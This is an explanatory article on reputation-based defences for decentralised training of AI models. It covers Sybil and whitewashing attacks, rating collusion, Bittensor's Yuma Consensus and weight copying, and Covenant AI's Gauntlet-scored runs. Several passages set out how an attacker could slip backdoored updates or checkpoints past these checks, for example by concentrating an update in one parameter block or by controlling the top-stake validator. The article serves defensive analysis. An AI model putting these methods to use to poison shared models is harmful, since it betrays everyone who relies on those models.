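Attackers keep higher reputations when the test misses some of their updates. Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, tested several defences against six attackers among 20 clients. They measured how often each defence rejected honest and hostile updates, then used those rates to simulate the clients' reputations. AutoDFL, which ranks updates by their accuracy and loss on test data, rejected only 49 per cent of backdoored updates when clients held uneven sets of clothing images. The attackers finished with an average reputation of 0.42, compared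 with 0.77 for honest clients. Another defence, DeepSight, rejected no updates, and the attackers kept a reputation of 0.76.

Bouchiha and Blanc also had the attackers wait before attacking. Multi-Krum still caught 98 to 99 per cent of the poisoned updates, but the share of honest updates it rejected rose from 7 per cent when the attack began at once to 26 per cent when it began in round 60. They suggest that waiting gives attackers time to blend in. Most of the rise, however, occurs because their version of Multi-Krum keeps 13 of the 20 updates in every round. During an attack, the six attackers account for six of the seven rejections, which leaves one for the 14 honest clients, or 7 per cent. While the attackers behave well, the rule still rejects seven of 20 updates, or 35 per cent, so honest clients lose reputation before the attack begins. Over 60 rounds without an attack and 40 with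 one, the average is 24 per cent.

The usual fix is to make reputation easier to lose than to gain. *Decentralized Federated Learning Based on Committees and Blockchain* (2022) adds one point for correct committee work and deducts points at an exponential rate for poor models and unanswered requests. Under a simpler scheme, where a good update adds one point and a bad one removes four, an attacker loses reputation if it poisons more than one round in five. But an honest hospital whose unusual data cause a quarter of its updates to fail would also lose an average of a quarter of a point per round.

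A network can also compare each client's recent record with its long-term one to detect a sudden change in behaviour. This works only after some bad updates have arrived, so it helps against repeated attacks but not against a backdoor that needs a single round.

### Starting again under a new name

An attacker with a poor record can escape it by registering a new identity, which is called whitewashing. In OpenCLAW-Nexus, an established node whose score has fallen to 0.2 needs ten good updates in a row to climb back above 0.5, the score at which a new identity starts. PoCQ also starts newcomers at 0.5, so a suspended attacker who can register a new key has no reason to wait for the suspension to end. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) gives every new client the maximum reputation of 1, so a client could erase any penalty by leaving and rejoining.

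The obvious response is to distrust newcomers. Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated the resulting loss in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, players meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. After each period, a fraction $\alpha$ of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

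Cooperation survives if players cannot change names, because everyone can punish a cheat in the next period, but a cheat who can change names freely returns as a newcomer and escapes punishment. The players could agree to stop cooperating permanently as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake would end all cooperation.

Friedman and Resnick's alternative is to make newcomers pay dues. Veterans cheat newcomers with probability $q$, and newcomers cooperate anyway. The value of $q$ has to be just high enough that a veteran gains nothing by cheating and starting again:

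1. A veteran who cheats another veteran gets 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1.
2. With probability $1-\alpha$, the cheat is still playing in the next period, now as a newcomer.
3. It then meets a veteran with probability $1-\alpha$. If that veteran cheats it, the newcomer loses 1 instead of gaining 1, a difference of 2.
4. As a veteran, it would have met a newcomer with probability $\alpha$ and could have gained an extra 1 by cheating them. It loses this chance too.

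Cheating does not pay if the expected loss is at least 1, so

$$(1-\alpha)\,q\,\bigl[2(1-\alpha)+\alpha\bigr] \ge 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q \ge \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)}$$

If 10 per cent of players leave each period ($\alpha = 0.1$), veterans must cheat newcomers about 58 per cent of the time. The average payoff per period falls from 1 to $1-\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, or 0.947. Veterans cheat honest newcomers as often as returning cheats, since nobody can tell the two apart. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes.

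In a training network, dues can take the form of unpaid work or rounds without a vote. Friedman and Resnick found that dues which benefit veterans waste less than a slow start, in which newcomers play for low stakes. Likewise, a network loses less by using newcomers' updates without rewarding them than by discarding the updates, but using them also exposes the model to poisoning. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network whose nodes answer questions and rank each other's answers. A new node must spend computation on passing tests in every field in which it claims ability, such as mathematics or programming. The tests discourage the creation of many identities, but their answers are of no use to anyone else.

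An entry fee would avoid the mistreatment of newcomers, but it affects rich and poor participants differently. In Friedman and Resnick's example, wealthy players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. With 10 per cent of players leaving each period, a fee would have to be about 111 units to deter a wealthy cheat. A poor player can expect to earn only 10 units from a lifetime of cooperating, and would stay out.

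They also propose an identifier that each person can obtain only once. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and signs a new key without seeing it, using a blind signature, so it cannot link the key to the person. Other players can then distrust anyone without a signed key and immediately trust newcomers who have one. This restores full cooperation, but everyone must trust the intermediary to issue only one key per person, as with the hospital credentials in TBFL, and a client that lost its key could not get another.

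### False praise and false blame

Many schemes calculate scores from participants' ratings of each other, so accomplices can give a rival falsely low ratings (bad-mouthing) or inflate each other's ratings (ballot-stuffing). PoCQ can remove validators whose votes contradict their own published measurements, but this works only if others can repeat the measurement.

von der Assen, Hunkeler and colleagues (2024), in *Reputation System based on Distributed Ledger to Secure Decentralized Federated Learning*, tested an attack on the ratings themselves. In their system, from the University of Zurich and partners, each node rates the models it receives by how similar they are to its own and writes the ratings to a ledger. A smart contract averages the ratings for each node, and the nodes use the averages as weights when they combine models. The contract also looks for outliers. If a node's average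 is $k$ standard deviations from the median of all nodes, with $k$ at least 1, the contract divides that average by $(2k)^2$. This applies only when the averages as a whole vary by more than a set amount.

In one experiment, ten nodes trained for ten rounds on handwritten digits. The scheme's accuracy stayed high with up to half the nodes adding heavy noise to their models, while the accuracy of plain averaging collapsed. The ratings split the nodes into two groups, and the noisy nodes rated each other even more highly than the honest nodes rated each other. In a separate test, hostile nodes began submitting random ratings in round five. The contract reduced their reputation to zero, and the honest nodes stopped using their models.

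Liars who coordinate can do more damage than liars who rate at random, because they can choose a victim. The published formula penalises a node for the ratings it receives, whoever gave them. Suppose ten nodes rate each other from 0 to 100, and every rating is 90 except that two colluders give one honest node 0. The victim's average is 70, and the other nodes' averages are 90. The standard deviation of these averages is 6, so the victim is 3.3 standard deviations from the median, and the contract divides its average by about 44, which cuts its reputation to less than 2. Taking the median of each node's ratings instead of the average would leave the victim at 90, but the median fails once most of the raters are liars.

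Ledger-based ratings also take time and cost money. Combining models took 0.33 seconds with Krum, 0.47 seconds with the ledger at its fastest, and 9.08 seconds with the ledger at Ethereum's 12-second interval between blocks. At Ethereum prices from April 2024, one training run would have cost $13 with three nodes and $79 with ten. The cost grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, since each node rates all the others.

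Many networks discourage false ratings by rewarding agreement. In Fortytwo, a node's influence depends partly on how well its rankings match the consensus. A validator who alone noticed a backdoor would therefore be punished for reporting it, as with Dong and colleagues' deposits. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* describes MagMell, where assessors instead stake reputation on a judgement, which is settled when later evidence arrives. In simulations, criticism was rarely settled because the evidence was seldom available. A warning about a backdoor would have the same problem, since the evidence might not appear until someone used the trigger.

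### Invented interactions

One person can use fake identities as accomplices. If a scheme counts good outcomes without checking who reported them, someone with two identities can have one approve the other's work 100 times. In the Beta model, that raises the second identity's score from 0.5 to 0.99. With more identities, they can create a network of fake partners that approve each other's work.

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that a broad class of scores cannot resist this. They represent participants as points in a graph, with links for the ratings or work that pass between them. A reputation function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so that renaming the participants changes nobody's score. No symmetric function is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score. The reason is that an attacker can copy the entire network:

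1. The attacker creates a fake counterpart for every participant and has the fakes rate each other exactly as the real participants do.
2. The graph now consists of two identical halves, and only the names differ.
3. A symmetric function must give each fake the same score as its original.
4. The attacker therefore owns an identity that ties with the most reputable participant, without having done any work.

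An attacker can exploit a symmetric reputation score, which does not depend on participants' names, by copying the whole network with fake participants. The copy needs no links to real participants, so honest members cannot prevent it by refusing to rate the fakes. Basic PageRank, which ranks web pages by their links, is symmetric. The proof that symmetric scores are vulnerable does not apply to a score computed from a trusted starting point, since renaming the trusted participants changes the result. Cheng and Friedman showed that some of these scores are Sybil-proof. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements for networks whose members do work for one another, such as file-sharing networks.

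EigenTrust, a method for file-sharing networks, uses a trusted starting point. Each peer divides its trust among the peers it has dealt with, and each peer's score is the sum of the trust it receives, weighted by the scores of those who give it. At every step of the calculation, a fraction $a$ of the total score returns to a set of pre-trusted peers. Suppose that honest peers give a fraction $x$ of their trust to Sybils, and that Sybils trust only each other. If the Sybils' total score is $s$ and the honest peers' is $h$, the calculation settles where

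$$\frac{s}{h} = \frac{(1-a)\,x}{a}$$

If $a$ is 15 per cent and honest peers give 1 per cent of their trust to Sybils, the Sybils hold 5.4 per cent of the total score, however many there are. If the fraction $a$ were instead shared equally among all identities, 90 Sybils among 100 would hold at least 90 per cent of the score, even if no honest peer trusted them.

The repair depends on the choice of pre-trusted peers. If one in ten is corrupt, attackers get 10 per cent of the score even if no honest peer trusts them. Attackers can also still farm reputation by behaving well for long enough to earn real trust from honest peers.

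Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, measured what cheating costs in money. Their data come from x402, a payment system that software agents use to buy online services, and cover 66 million payments over 157 days. The task is to rank service providers that a buyer has not used before. They compared three simple rankings with three of their own:

- **Usage** counts the buyers who have paid a provider. An attacker can pay its own provider from fake accounts and lose only the transaction fee, about $0.017 each time.
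- **Co-user count** considers only buyers who share a provider with the person asking. A fake buyer qualifies by making one tiny payment to that shared provider.
- **Co-user spending** adds up what those buyers have paid the candidate. One fake buyer can qualify in the same way, then pay the attacker's provider a large sum that the attacker keeps.
- **Flow** treats payments as pipes. It starts from the person asking and measures how much can pass through their known providers, then through other customers of those providers, to the candidate. **Summed flow** and **amplified flow** relax its limits to produce more useful rankings.

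With the flow ratings, every route to the attacker's provider passes through a payment from a fake buyer to a provider that the person asking for the rating already uses. The attacker cannot get that money back. An attacker who spends $m$ dollars on such payments therefore gets a score of at most $m$, however many identities it creates. For example, a thousand fake buyers who each spend one cent produce a score of at most 10.

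The table covers 813 buyers, who had spent $41,331 between them. The second column shows how often the top provider in each ranking was the new provider that the buyer chose next.

| Rating | Correct first choice | Cost of ranking first for all buyers | Cost of reaching every top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Co-user spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Co-user count | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
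| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow predicts almost as well as the co-user count and costs 23 times as much to cheat. Topping the usage ranking is expensive only because it takes 12.8 million fake payments to overtake the most popular provider. Targeting a single buyer costs much less. Under amplified flow, ranking first for the largest buyer costs $291, or 2.3 per cent of what that buyer had spent.

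The guarantee assumes that the attacker owns none of the buyer's known providers and that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker. An attacker who first sold a real service would break both assumptions. A buyer who has made no payments gets no ratings, and a new provider has no score until another customer tries it. The test measures what buyers chose next, which may reflect popularity more than quality.

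A training network could adapt the idea by having each validator start from clients whose work it has tested itself. But each validator would then have its own scores, and a reputation-weighted vote requires scores that all validators agree on. The network could agree on a common starting set of clients, as EigenTrust does, but someone has to choose them.

Another repair is to charge a fee for each interaction, which honest users also have to pay. In Stefanović's blockchain, validators earn reputation by processing signed statements, so they could inflate their scores by submitting statements to themselves. The protocol destroys part of each fee, and he proves that the cost of this attack grows in proportion to the reputation gained. The protection is weaker if the fees go to a treasury or back to the validators.

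### Leaders who stay ahead

A scheme can concentrate power without any attack if a high score brings more chances to earn points. *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow* (2025) describes a scheme that gives committee seats to nodes with high reputations and a bonus to nodes that make steady, good contributions. Suppose a network has 20 equally good clients, gives five seats to those with the highest scores, and adds a point for each round in a seat. The first five clients to get seats will keep them as long as they do the work correctly, because the other 15 can't earn those points.

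Drawing seats by lot gives participants with lower reputations a chance. PoCQ chooses each round's leader by lot, with odds proportional to reputation, because Abed and colleagues expected that always choosing the highest score would let one participant take over. But PoCQ also weights updates by reputation when it averages them. A hospital with unusual patients may have a score of 0.1, when a typical hospital has 1, because its updates often fail the test. Its update then gets a tenth of the weight of a typical hospital's, so the model learns little about its patients, and its next update still looks unusual and may fail again.

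An average reputation score can hide unfair treatment of honest clients with unusual data. In Bouchiha and Blanc's simulation with clothing images divided unevenly among clients, honest clients under Multi-Krum had an average reputation of 0.80, with little variation between them. However, the simulation rejects every honest client's update with the same probability, so it cannot show whether the scheme treats unusual clients fairly. In reality, the same few clients with unusual data may be rejected every time. If those clients received all the rejections, their scores would be about as low as the attackers', and the average would barely change.

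Shared blame has a similar effect. *Fast, Private, and Protected* lowers the reputation of every client that trained in a failed round and chooses clients for later rounds partly by reputation. Suppose a failed round halves a client's score and each successful one raises it by 10 per cent. An honest client that trained alongside an attacker then needs eight successful rounds to recover, and these take longer to accumulate because its lower score means it is chosen less often.

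Stefanović limits concentration by setting a maximum and a minimum reputation. The maximum stops established validators from pulling ever further ahead, and the minimum gives newcomers some voting power. Both limits also narrow the gap between established and new validators' scores, which makes Sybil attacks easier.

Concentration of voting weight is hard even to measure when one operator can use several accounts. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya et al., 2025) proves that many common measures of inequality are not Sybil-proof, including the Gini coefficient. This coefficient is 0 when all shares are equal and close to 1 when one participant holds almost everything. If one operator holds 91 of 100 units of voting weight and nine others hold one each, the Gini coefficient is 0.81. If that operator splits its weight among 91 accounts, every account holds one unit and the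 coefficient falls to 0, though the operator still controls 91 per cent of the votes.

### Sold and stolen accounts

Anyone who has an account's private key can use its reputation score. Stefanović makes reputation non-transferable, which stops owners from moving points between accounts but not from selling the key. An attacker could avoid the months of honest work needed to farm reputation by buying several established accounts or copying keys from a poorly protected computer. OpenCLAW-Nexus keeps a node's score for up to 100 cycles of absence, so a recently abandoned account is still valuable.

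Trade in accounts can encourage good behaviour. Friedman and Resnick cite the economist Steven Tadelis, who found that participants who can sell their names when they leave have a reason to protect them until the end. In another of his models, sales from skilled to less skilled owners make reputation less informative but not worthless. But these models concern ordinary business, where a buyer wants to keep earning from the name. An attacker who needs only one round has no such reason to protect it.

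Networks can make accounts harder to sell by tying them to something the owner will not give up. A hospital is unlikely to sell a key that represents its licence, and its licensing board can revoke a stolen credential once someone reports the theft. A deposit helps less, because the buyer can reimburse the seller. Open networks without credentials mostly have to limit the damage by giving old behaviour less weight.

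If a scheme forgets past behaviour faster, a bought, stolen or farmed score stays useful for less time, but honest clients' scores become less stable. The table uses the OpenCLAW-Nexus formula with its own fading factor of 0.95 and with three others. The last column estimates how often an honest client with a long record would be below the voting floor of 0.3 if 55 per cent of its updates passed the test.

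| Fading factor per round | Bad updates before a perfect score falls below 0.5 | Before it falls below 0.3 | Time the honest client spends below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 120 | Almost none |
| 0.95 | 14 | 24 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 12 | 1.4% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 6 | 7% |

With a forgetting factor of 0.80, the attacker loses its vote after six bad updates instead of 24, but the honest client can also lose its vote after a short run of bad luck. Faster forgetting can also favour established committee members, who renew their records every round, while the scores of clients who are offline or waiting for a seat may fade.

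A network can try to get both benefits by forgetting good behaviour quickly and bad behaviour slowly. This stops attackers from relying on an old record and makes established leaders keep earning their position. But keeping failures on record for longer disadvantages clients with unusual data and gives anyone with a damaged score a stronger reason to abandon it. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* therefore argues that a fresh identity must be worth less than a damaged one, which is possible only if creating an identity requires spending some resource.

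## How have these defences worked in open networks that pay real money?

Nearly all the results so far come from simulations in which the designers of a defence also wrote the attacks. By contrast, strangers can register freely and earn rewards worth money on Bittensor, the network that hosted the Teutonic competition. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), Bittensor's token, TAO, had a market value of about $3.4 billion in March 2026, and the network had 128 active subnets with up to 256 participants each. Miners, who do the work, get 41 per cent of the new tokens that a subnet receives, the validators who score them get 41 per cent, and the subnet's owner gets 18 per cent.

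The developer Covenant AI, formerly Templar, used Bittensor to train two language models on strangers' computers. Both runs relied on a scoring system called Gauntlet.

### How Gauntlet scores a peer

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a system in which validators do not vote on individual updates. They keep a score for each peer, as Gauntlet calls its clients, and the network averages the updates of the 15 peers with the best scores. A round works as follows:

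1. Each peer trains the current model, compresses its update and uploads it to its own cloud storage during a short window at the end of the round. Validators ignore uploads outside the window.
2. A validator runs cheap checks on many peers, always including the current top 15. It checks that the update arrived in the right format and that the peer's copy of the model is up to date.
3. It picks a few peers at random and measures how much each update lowers the model's loss on randomly chosen text.
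4. It ranks these peers against each other and adjusts a long-term rating for each.
5. It measures the same updates on the text that each peer had to train on, and compares the two gains.
6. It multiplies the peer's rating by its record in step 5. The 15 peers with the highest results each supply a fifteenth of the next average.

The measurement in step 3 is the difference in loss before and after the update:

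$$\text{LossScore} = L(\theta) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the current model, $\Delta$ for the peer's update and $\beta$ for a step smaller than the one used in training, which reduces the noise. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the peer scores 0.003. The same peer can get very different scores in consecutive rounds. The ranking of peers within a round is steadier, so Gauntlet feeds only the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A score of 0.003 raises a peer's rating if its rivals scored 0.001 and lowers it if they scored 0.005. Like Zeno, the method picks the best of the submitted updates and sets no minimum score.

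The loss score alone would reward copying. Every peer's update is public, so a peer could download a good one and submit it as its own, or register twice and submit one update under both names. Gauntlet therefore gives each peer its own text in each round and keeps a running record, $\mu$:

$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}(\text{gain on assigned text} - \text{gain on random text})$$

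A model improves most on text it has just trained on. If an update lowers the loss by 0.004 on the assigned text and 0.003 on random text, the sign is +1. A copier's update was trained on someone else's text, so the sign is as likely to be −1 as +1 and $\mu$ stays near zero, which keeps the final score near zero too. For an honest peer that passes nine comparisons in ten, $\mu$ settles near 0.8. However, an operator could get around the check by training one update on the texts assigned to two identities and submitting it under both names, since it would improve the model more on each of those texts than on random text.

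The synchronisation check in step 2 compares only two parameter values from each tensor, or block of parameters, in the peer's model with the validator's. Gauntlet ends each round by keeping only the sign of the averaged update, so every parameter moves up or down by exactly one learning rate, the fixed step size. The average gap between the peer's values and the validator's, divided by the learning rate, is therefore roughly the number of rounds between the two models. The peer fails if this number is more than three. Each failure multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75, so five in a row leave less than a quarter of it.

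Pay rises with the square of a peer's score, which discourages operators from splitting their hardware among many peers. But the top 15 peers have equal weight in the average, so an attacker who cares more about influencing the model than about pay would do better to split its hardware. Eight peers in the top 15 would give it more than half of the weight.

### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

Lidin and colleagues ran Gauntlet for 20,000 rounds to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters on educational web pages. Anyone could register, and peers could freely change the supplied training program. Validators tested five peers per round. The table compares the model's percentage scores on three public tests of everyday reasoning and school science with those of a model of the same size that the team trained conventionally.

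| Model | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet, open to anyone | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| Conventional training | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |

The open run's loss fell faster than the conventional run's during the first half. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that the payments led peers to process more text than the default 400,000 tokens per round. Nobody can check this, because peers send only updates. The open run processed an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens in total, compared with 120 billion for the conventional run, so the two may have had different amounts of training.

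The team also tested the rating on three simulated peers. One processed twice the default amount of text, one was three rounds behind, and one behaved as expected. The rating soon ranked them correctly. None of the simulated peers tried to damage the model.

Lidin and colleagues name two dangers that remain with Gauntlet. A peer may do harm that the scoring does not detect, and a single bad update may enter the average before the peer's score falls. Their example of the second is an update large enough to wreck the average on its own, so Gauntlet scales every update to the same length before averaging. The researchers report that scaling significantly reduced the effect of faulty peers, but give no figures.

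Scaling limits the size of an attacker's update, but the attacker can still concentrate it in one part of the model. Suppose the model has 1,000 equal blocks of parameters and honest peers spread their updates evenly over them. Each honest update has a length of about 0.03 in any one block, and 14 of them pointing the same way add up to 0.44. An attacker who puts its entire update, of length 1, into that block outweighs them all. Because only the sign of the total counts, the attacker decides which way most of the block's parameters move.

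Random testing also gives a trusted peer time to attack. If 30 peers are active and a validator tests five, a top peer that starts sending poisoned updates has an 83 per cent chance of escaping the loss test in the first round and a 58 per cent chance of escaping it for three rounds in a row. A poisoned update can also pass the test, because a backdoor need not raise the loss on either text.

### Covenant-72B

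*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run that used Gauntlet. The run started on 12 September 2025 and trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each peer needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre processors. In each round, a peer trained alone for 20 minutes, then compressed its update by a factor of more than 146 and exchanged it with the others over ordinary internet connections, which took about 70 seconds.

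A mean of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of these updates were averaged, with a maximum of 20. The other 7.5 cannot all be counted as attacks, because they include updates from spare peers as well as updates that failed the checks or looked copied. Gauntlet deliberately keeps more peers active than it needs so that a spare can replace any peer that drops out.

At least 70 registered identities contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the number of participants, because a Bittensor identity can change hands. But one operator can hold several identities, so there could be fewer than 70 independent parties. The hardware requirement makes extra identities expensive, which limits Sybils better than any rule in Gauntlet does. Even so, an operator with nine qualifying peers, or 72 B200s, would supply more than half of the updates averaged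 in a typical round.

Covenant-72B scored about as well as centrally trained models of similar size, which shows that an open run can cope with peers who come and go, make mistakes or try to get paid for little work. This result is much weaker evidence about deliberate poisoning. Neither run included known attackers, so nobody knows whether anyone attacked or how many attackers the system stopped. Both teams judged their models by ordinary benchmarks, which miss backdoors.

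Miners worked hard to increase their payments. Covenant AI's progress post, *Checkpoint-One*, reports that miners sped up their software and that the team responded by shortening the time allowed for each round. The team also changed the training schedule when fewer peers than expected took part. The developer made these decisions without a vote by a committee of validators.

### The validator with the most stake

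Gauntlet allows many validators, but Lidin and colleagues explain that the one with the most stake supplies the list of the top 15 peers. It also supplies the checkpoints, the saved copies of the model that peers load when they join late or fall behind. The paper describes this arrangement as a simplification that a later version could remove.

During Covenant AI's 72-billion-parameter run, that validator sometimes ran out of memory or became unstable, and other peers then lost their place in the training. These failures were accidental, but a hostile owner of the same machine could do more damage by listing 15 of its own peers or publishing a checkpoint containing a backdoor. The other validators' scores would still influence who got paid, but the peers would average the updates on the hostile validator's list. An honest peer that refused to follow the list would drift away from the model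 everyone else was training and fail the synchronisation check.

An attacker can therefore ignore the loss test, the rating and the assigned text, and try to gain the most stake.

### How Bittensor combines validators' scores

Pay depends on all the validators of a subnet together. Every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes, the blockchain combines their scores by a rule called Yuma Consensus. A validator's scores for all the miners add up to 1, and its influence depends on its stake. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* defines the consensus score of miner $j$ as

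$$\overline{W}_j = \arg\max_w \left( \sum_i S_i \cdot \{W_{ij} \ge w\} \ge \kappa \right)$$

where $S_i$ is validator $i$'s share of the stake, $W_{ij}$ is the score it gives the miner, and $\kappa$ is normally one half. In words, it is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake are willing to give. The rule cuts any higher score down to this level and leaves lower ones alone.

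Suppose honest validators hold 75 per cent of the stake and score an honest miner at 0.9 and a lazy one at 0.1. A dishonest validator with the other 25 per cent owns the lazy miner and scores it at 1 and the honest miner at 0. Without the cut, the lazy miner would get 32.5 per cent of the miners' pay. With the cut, it gets 12.9 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent it would get from the honest validators' scores alone.

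The dishonest validator also loses pay. A validator earns through bonds, which give it a share in each miner's success. Its bond with a miner moves towards its part of the miner's total stake-weighted score after the cut, closing only 10 per cent of the gap each time. In the example, the dishonest validator's pay falls towards 3.2 per cent of the validators' total, compared with the 25 per cent it would have earned by scoring honestly. The lazy miner's extra 2.9 points don't make up for this loss.

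This protection disappears once the dishonest side has most of the stake. If the same validator held 55 per cent, the consensus score would be 1 for the lazy miner and 0 for the honest one, and the lazy miner would collect everything. Bittensor's guarantees all assume that honest participants hold most of the stake.

In practice, a party with less than half the stake can be dangerous, because honest validators disagree with each other. Bittensor simulated networks of 512 participants, 64 of them validators, in which honest parties held 60 per cent of the stake. To keep that share, the honest side's miners had to do 60 per cent of the useful work if all validators agreed exactly, but 73 per cent if their scores varied by 40 per cent around the average. Bittensor typically observes variation of between 20 and 40 per cent. Wide disagreement makes it easier to pass off favouritism as an honest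 difference of opinion. Bittensor calls the result a "40% stake + 30% utility attack", in which a party with 40 per cent of the stake, whose miners do 30 per cent of the useful work, can gain a majority over time.

Yuma Consensus weights votes by stake, not reputation. A validator that scores accurately for years gains influence only through the tokens it earns, and a newcomer can buy enough tokens to match that influence in a day.

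### Why copying other validators pays

Testing miners costs money, and the scores have to be public so that participants can check who was paid and why. A validator can therefore skip the tests and submit the latest consensus scores instead. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that copying scores has often earned more than honest evaluation, even before counting the savings on hardware.

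Suppose two miners each have a consensus score of 0.50. An honest validator measures them with a little noise and submits 0.55 and 0.45. The rule cuts the 0.55 to 0.50, so its scores count for only 0.95 in total instead of 1.00. A validator that copies the consensus submits 0.50 and 0.50, loses nothing and earns about 5 per cent more per token. Token holders can delegate their stake to any validator for a share of its rewards, so the copier's higher return also attracts more stake, which gives it more voting weight.

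Copying removes the benefit of having several validators. If four out of five copy the fifth, the fifth's score decides the result, including any mistakes, although the blockchain shows five scores in close agreement.

In Yuma Consensus, a validator that scores a miner at zero gets no bond with that miner. The system therefore penalises anyone who is the only one to notice a backdoor, as Dong and colleagues' deposits do.

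Bittensor uses commit-and-reveal to counter validators who copy others' scores. Validators submit encrypted scores, which the blockchain reveals automatically after a set delay, so copiers see only old scores. An earlier version used hashes published in advance, as PoCQ does for updates. Each hash included a random number, because otherwise a validator who submitted the same scores twice would have produced the same hash and revealed the scores.

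*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the foundation behind the network, simulated the earlier version. It replayed about 46 hours of real scores from 30 subnets and added a copier with 5 per cent of the stake in each subnet.

- On 20 subnets, a long enough delay brought the copier's return per token below that of the median validator. Five subnets needed only 1.2 hours, and two needed almost 23.
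- On the other ten, the copier still did at least as well as the median validator at every delay tested.
- On none did the return fall below 82 per cent of the median.

The last figure matters because a copier could instead close its validator and delegate its stake to an honest one, which would keep 18 per cent of the reward by default. A copier who earns 95 per cent of the median return, as on five of the subnets, is still better off than a delegator, so copying would continue.

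When miners' relative quality barely changes, copying old scores works almost as well as copying new ones, and Bittensor acknowledges that nothing can prevent copying then. A long training run with the same peers on top for days would be easy to exploit this way. Longer delays also hurt new miners, who may lose their places before validators' scores for them take effect. Secrecy does not stop colluding validators from sending each other their scores privately.

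For work whose quality nobody can check afterwards, the working paper suggests peer prediction, which pays two validators according to how much more often they agree when rating the same miner than when rating different ones. If both call every miner good, they agree equally often in both cases and earn nothing. If they test the miners, they might agree 90 per cent of the time about the same one and 50 per cent about different ones, and they earn the difference. The paper did not test this idea.

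### Who holds the stake

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how concentrated stake was, using daily records of 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held about 90 per cent of the stake. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets held 51 per cent of the stake, enough to control Yuma Consensus. Stake was less concentrated in larger and older subnets.

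Most of the wallets belonged to miners, who have less need for stake, so counting all wallets overstates how concentrated ownership is among those who vote. Among validators alone, the richest 1 per cent held a median of 66 per cent of the stake. A large validator may also vote with stake that many people have delegated to it and could withdraw. However, one person can own several wallets, which makes the real concentration higher. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. Their data end the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so the present distribution may differ.

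Lui and Sun also found that rewards followed stake much more closely than performance. For validators, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95. For miners, the correlation between performance and reward was only 0.10 to 0.30. The miners' figure is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, because Lui and Sun measured performance by Bittensor's trust score, which is the share of a miner's scores that remains after clipping. A bad miner that every validator scores equally low has perfect trust but earns almost nothing. High rewards may also partly cause high stake, since participants can stake the tokens they earn.

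One proposal is to cap the stake that counts for any one wallet at the 88th percentile of its subnet, which raised the number of wallets needed for a majority in the data studied. But an owner can avoid either a cap or square-root weighting by splitting the stake among several wallets.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, wrote that the network's promise that no single entity controls it "is a lie", as reported in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). He accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, of four actions against the company:

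- suspending token payments to its subnets
- taking away its power to moderate its own community channels
- shutting down its subnet infrastructure without agreement
- selling tokens publicly at moments of conflict to put pressure on the company

Steeves disputed this the next day. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, he denied that he could suspend payments to a subnet. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* reports that he said Dare had closed the channels himself. The same article reports that he acknowledged selling some of his tokens in Covenant's three subnets, which he said were not running, and that he put the sales at less than 1 per cent of his investment in the project.

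The public record does not settle who was right. Bittensor's *Governance* states that upgrades and other privileged changes go through three keys of the Opentensor Foundation, known as the Triumvirate, and that there is currently no on-chain voting. Whoever holds these keys can change Yuma Consensus itself, regardless of the stake-weighted scores. Dare alleged that Steeves effectively controls all three. A planned system would add a second stage of review, but Bittensor's *Governance Plan* notes that developers had not released it as of June 2026.

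The training project also depended heavily on Covenant AI, which wrote the software, managed the run and owned the subnet. When the company left Bittensor, the project left too. The 72-billion-parameter model remained available because Covenant AI had published it under an open licence. By June, the Teutonic competition was running on Subnet 3, where Covenant AI had trained its model. Steeves responded to the departure by announcing a form of subnet ownership tied to how long owners lock up their tokens, so that investors would have advance warning if an owner planned to leave.

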